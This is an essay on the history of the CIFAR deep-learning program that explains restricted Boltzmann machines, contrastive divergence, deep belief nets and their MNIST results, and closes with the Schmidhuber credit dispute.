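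Bruno Olshausen joined later. His *Biographical Sketch* dates his fellowship from 2008 to 2019. He taught at the 2007 summer school before he became a Fellow, so being on the teaching list doesn't prove that someone was a Fellow.

Salakhutdinov began his doctorate only after a chance meeting with Hinton in 2005, so he wasn't a founder either. He told Hemmadi that Hinton, his former teacher, invited him to his office to see "something really cool". He said he "got sold" after Hinton showed him the mathematics of training a network one layer at a time.

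### What the founders worked on

Weiss worked on both human and machine vision. In 2002 he, Eero Simoncelli and Edward Adelson published an explanation of several illusions in which people misjudge how a shape is moving. They assumed that the eye's measurements are noisy and that the brain expects most things to move slowly. In a simplified version with one direction of motion, the best guess at the speed is

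v = m × P / (P + N),

where m is the measured speed, P is the variance of the speeds the viewer expects, centred on zero, and N is the variance of the measurement noise. Suppose m is 10 and P is 4. For a sharp, high-contrast shape, N might be 1, and the best guess is 8. For a faint shape N might be 4, and the best guess falls to 5. People do tend to see faint shapes as moving more slowly. With two directions of motion, the same assumptions predict that a thin rhombus moving sideways will seem to drift diagonally when it is faint. Weiss showed moving rhombuses at the summer schools. His work was close to what the mandate asked for, since a single calculation could explain a human error and also guide a machine.

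Fleet had studied motion too, and had held posts in computing and psychology at Queen's University in Ontario. He moved to Toronto from the Palo Alto Research Center in November 2003, a month before Hinton's workshop on neural computation in Vancouver. LeCun had the most practical experience, from his work on neural networks that read cheques. In *Yann LeCun*, CIFAR describes his interests as "computational and biological models of learning and perception", a description that also fits the program.

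Bengio had worked at Bell Labs with both LeCun and Vapnik, so he knew neural networks and support vector machines from the people who built them. In 2005 he and two of his students, Olivier Delalleau and Nicolas Le Roux, published a mathematical argument against relying on support vector machines. Their example was the task of deciding whether a row of d zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A support vector machine with the most popular kernel needs at least 2^(d−1) training examples to represent the answer, which is 524,288 for a row of 20. A neural network can represent it with about 20 hidden units. Recognizing photographs is a different kind of problem, and a network with enough units may still fail to learn the right weights. But the result gave the group a reason to keep looking for a way to train deep networks.

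Hinton, Weiss, Bengio, LeCun and Fleet all worked in computer science departments, and none ran a biology laboratory. Several had training in psychology or neuroscience, but the program had to get new experimental findings about the brain from guests and later members. When CIFAR advertised a junior fellowship in NCAP for 2011, it still asked for research on how visual systems can be learned, "preferably with some relevance to biological visual systems".

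### How a restricted Boltzmann machine learns

The best-known result of the program's first years was a method for training a network with many layers, mostly without labels. The method builds the network out of restricted Boltzmann machines, which Paul Smolensky described in 1986 under the name "harmoniums", according to the slides from Hinton's 2007 NIPS tutorial, *Deep Belief Nets*.

A restricted Boltzmann machine has one layer of visible units, which hold the data, and one layer of hidden units, which learn to detect features. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, and units in the same layer don't connect to each other. Each unit is either on (1) or off (0), partly by chance. Given an image, hidden unit j turns on with probability

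P(hⱼ = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = bⱼ + v₁w₁ⱼ + v₂w₂ⱼ + …

Here the v's are the states of the visible units, the w's are the weights, and bⱼ is an offset. If x is 0, the unit turns on half the time, and if x is 2, it turns on about 88% of the time. The same formula works in the other direction, so the hidden units can also produce an image.

The weights give every combination of visible and hidden states an energy. Leaving out the offsets, it is

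E = −Σ vᵢhⱼwᵢⱼ,

and the machine produces a combination with a probability proportional to e^(−E). Low-energy combinations are therefore common. Training should lower the energy of states that go with real images and raise the energy of others. To do this exactly, a program would have to run the machine back and forth between its layers for a very long time to find out which images it tends to produce, and then do it again after each change to the weights.

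Contrastive divergence takes a shortcut by stopping after one round trip:

1. Set the visible units to a training image.
2. Turn the hidden units on or off, using the probabilities above. Record which pairs of visible and hidden units are on together.
3. Use the hidden units to make a reconstruction of the image on the visible units.
4. Set the hidden units again, this time from the reconstruction, and record the pairs again.
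5. Change each weight by Δw = ε × (⟨vh⟩data − ⟨vh⟩reconstruction).

The angle brackets stand for how often the two units are on together, averaged over a batch of images, and ε is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. Suppose that a certain pixel and a certain feature are on together 60% of the time for the data and 40% of the time for the reconstructions. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight between them changes by

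0.1 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.02.

The larger weight makes the two units more likely to be on together next time. If they had been on together more often in the reconstructions than in the data, the weight would have gone down. Once every pair is on together equally often, on average, in the data and the reconstructions, the weights stop changing, apart from random jitter.

The rule needs no labels, and each change depends only on the two units that the weight connects. This appealed to people who wanted a theory of the brain, since a real connection between nerve cells could plausibly respond to the activity at its two ends. But the machine uses the same weight in both directions, which is one of the features that make it hard to see how a brain could use standard backpropagation.

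### Building a deep belief net

Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh used these machines to solve an old problem in networks of hidden causes. If a lawn is wet, rain or a sprinkler could be the cause. Once you know that it rained, the sprinkler becomes a less likely explanation, even though sprinklers don't affect the weather. Statisticians call this "explaining away". With hundreds of possible causes in each layer, a program can't easily work out one without considering the others.

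Osindero (2005), in *A fast learning algorithm for deep belief nets*, an abstract for a talk at Berkeley that October, described a way to cancel this effect so that a program could learn "one layer at a time". The procedure is simple:

1. Train a restricted Boltzmann machine on the images.
2. Freeze its weights and run every image through it. The states of the hidden units become a new set of data.
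3. Train another restricted Boltzmann machine on those data, so that it learns features of features.
4. Repeat for as many layers as needed, then fine-tune all the weights together.

"A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets" proves that, under certain conditions, adding a layer can raise a lower bound on the probability that the network gives to the training data. This result provides some theoretical support for stacking restricted Boltzmann machines, but it doesn't guarantee that a deeper network will recognize digits better. Hinton's tutorial credits Teh with the idea of viewing the network as a stack of these machines.

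The network in the 2006 paper took in 784 pixels and had hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units. Ten label units, one for each digit, joined the top layer, so training did use labels at that stage. It had about 1.7 million weights. Before fine-tuning it misread 2.49% of the 10,000 test digits in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Fine-tuning cut that to 1.25%, and the paper compared the result with these rivals:

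| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Deep belief net | 1.25% |
| Support vector machine | 1.4% |
| Best ordinary network trained with backpropagation | 1.51% |
| Nearest neighbour (copy the label of the most similar training image) | 2.8% |

The deep belief net made 125 mistakes and the support vector machine made 140, a difference that could be luck. None of the four methods used information about which pixels are next to each other, and none added distorted copies of the training digits. Methods that did so had already reached an error rate of 0.4%, as the paper reported. Osindero's abstract says only that the model beat "discriminative learning algorithms", meaning those that learn only to tell the classes apart, which was true of the ones compared here.

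The result was still important because a deep network had matched or beaten the support vector machine in a test that gave neural networks no advantage, and it could also generate its own digits. Nick Frosst, who took Hinton's course in 2011 and later co-founded the AI company Cohere, told Hemmadi that Hinton ran a network in reverse to draw a six "that nobody's seen before".

### The test in Montréal and the end of layer-by-layer training

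Bengio's group quickly tested why the method worked. In *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* (2006), Bengio, Pascal Lamblin, Dan Popovici and Hugo Larochelle trained deep networks on the same digits from different starting points. Deep networks that started from random weights had the old problem with depth, misreading 2.4% of the test digits while a network with a single hidden layer misread 1.9%. Starting from a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines reduced the error to 1.2%.

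The group then replaced the Boltzmann machines with autoassociators, small networks that learn to copy their input through a hidden layer. The error was 1.4%, nearly as low, so the benefit didn't depend on Hinton's Boltzmann machines. When they trained each layer with labels instead, the error was 2.0%. Both training layer by layer and learning without labels seemed to matter.

They concluded that this early training, called pretraining, helped mostly by starting backpropagation near a good solution. To check this, they shrank the top hidden layer to 20 units so that it couldn't memorize the digits by itself. The pretrained networks still fitted the training digits perfectly, but the deep network with random starting weights did not. In 2010 Dumitru Erhan, Bengio and others gave more weight to a different explanation, that pretraining keeps a network from fitting chance patterns in the training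 data.

Most researchers later dropped layer-by-layer pretraining. Today's language models also go through "pretraining", but this trains all the layers at once. One reason for the change was a simpler unit, which outputs its summed input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is 1 whenever its output is positive, so the error signal doesn't shrink at every layer as it does with the older S-shaped curve. A 2010 paper by Hinton and Vinod Nair used these units to improve restricted Boltzmann machines, though the units later helped make those machines unnecessary. In a 2015 review in Nature, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote that pretraining was needed only for small data sets.

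Layer-by-layer training persuaded people to try deep networks again. In 2009, Hinton's students used deep belief nets, which were trained this way, to recognize speech sounds, and speech recognition was the first field where deep learning began to beat the established methods. People later found that they could train deep networks without the layer-by-layer step.

### How much the program caused

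Hinton called the CIFAR program "crucial" in a 2014 profile that Farrow quotes. He told the University of Toronto that the group's unofficial meetings before the yearly conference in Vancouver were "very important", because a fairly small group could discuss unpublished ideas and "didn't need to waste time describing basic things". He also thanked Chaviva Hošek and Mel Silverman, and said that Silverman had helped sketch out the proposal. His later success and his gratitude to his backers may have colored these memories, but he knew the program firsthand.

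The summer school programs suggest that deep belief nets had become a shared project of Toronto and Montréal by 2007. Hinton was already teaching them at the first school in 2005. In August 2006 Le Roux, from Bengio's group, gave a talk on the theory of deep belief nets, according to CIAR, and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, from LeCun's group, presented a different way to learn features without labels. Four of the student talks that CIAR lists for 2007 have restricted Boltzmann machines or deep belief nets in their titles, and three of those speakers worked with Bengio.

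The method might have spread almost as fast without CIFAR. Hinton also lectured at the Université de Montréal in 2005 and 2006, and Osindero presented the work in Berkeley before the paper appeared. The three Turing Award winners, Hinton, LeCun and Bengio, also hardly needed CIFAR to introduce them. Hinton met LeCun in Paris in 1985 and examined his thesis, and LeCun then worked in Hinton's laboratory for a year. Although the three shared ideas at the meetings, neither Bengio nor LeCun co-authored any of Hinton's refereed journal papers from 2004 to 2014.

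The members' research had also begun before the program, and other funders were paying for it. Bengio had held a Canada Research Chair since 2000. In 2001, Hinton and Guy Mayraz trained stacks of feature detectors on digits, one layer after another, with a separate stack for each digit. Hinton published contrastive divergence in 2002. The 2006 paper added a single network for all the digits, a theoretical reason for stacking, and the fine-tuning. The idea of training stacked layers one at a time therefore predates the program, although CIFAR can take some credit for what happened to it after 2004.

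The biggest success, the network with which Hinton, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever won the 2012 ImageNet contest, owed even more to outsiders. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* argues that the network needed two things that no neural network researcher had supplied. One was ImageNet itself, a set of 14 million labelled images built by Fei-Fei Li's team, who were hardly thinking about neural networks. The other was Nvidia's software for running general calculations on graphics chips, which let the Toronto group train hundreds of times faster than on an ordinary processor. The network's design was close to LeCun's from the 1990s, but with 60 million adjustable numbers instead of 60,000. It learned from labels and used no layer-by-layer pretraining. Li and Nvidia could have done their part without CIFAR, but the win also required people who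 were ready to train a large neural network when the data and chips arrived, and the program had helped to keep such people together.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who led a rival group in Lugano, Switzerland, objects that this circle has written its own history and left out earlier work elsewhere. In a critique published soon after the 2015 Nature review, he said the review neglected, among other work, the deep networks that Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa trained layer by layer in Ukraine in 1965, and Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 description of the calculation behind backpropagation. He also pointed to his own 1991 system, a stack of networks for sequences. Each network learned to predict its next input and sent the network above only the inputs it failed to predict, so the stack was also trained layer by layer without labels.

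LeCun replied with a personal criticism, telling The New York Times in 2016 that Schmidhuber "keeps claiming credit he doesn't deserve". In 2020, Hinton gave a more useful answer to a later critique. He said he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation, and admitted that the 1986 paper had failed to cite earlier inventors because its authors didn't know about them. He did claim to have shown clearly that the method could learn interesting internal representations, and said this had made it popular.

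That is a fair defence of the 1986 paper, but it doesn't answer the point about layer-by-layer training. Schmidhuber's 1991 system was quite different from a deep belief net, and Hinton need not have taken the idea from him, but the strategy was older than the program. Schmidhuber's group also has a good claim to have shown early that pretraining was unnecessary. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and his colleagues in Lugano trained large, ordinary networks on a graphics chip, using plain backpropagation and many distorted copies of the MNIST digits, and reduced the error to 0.35%.
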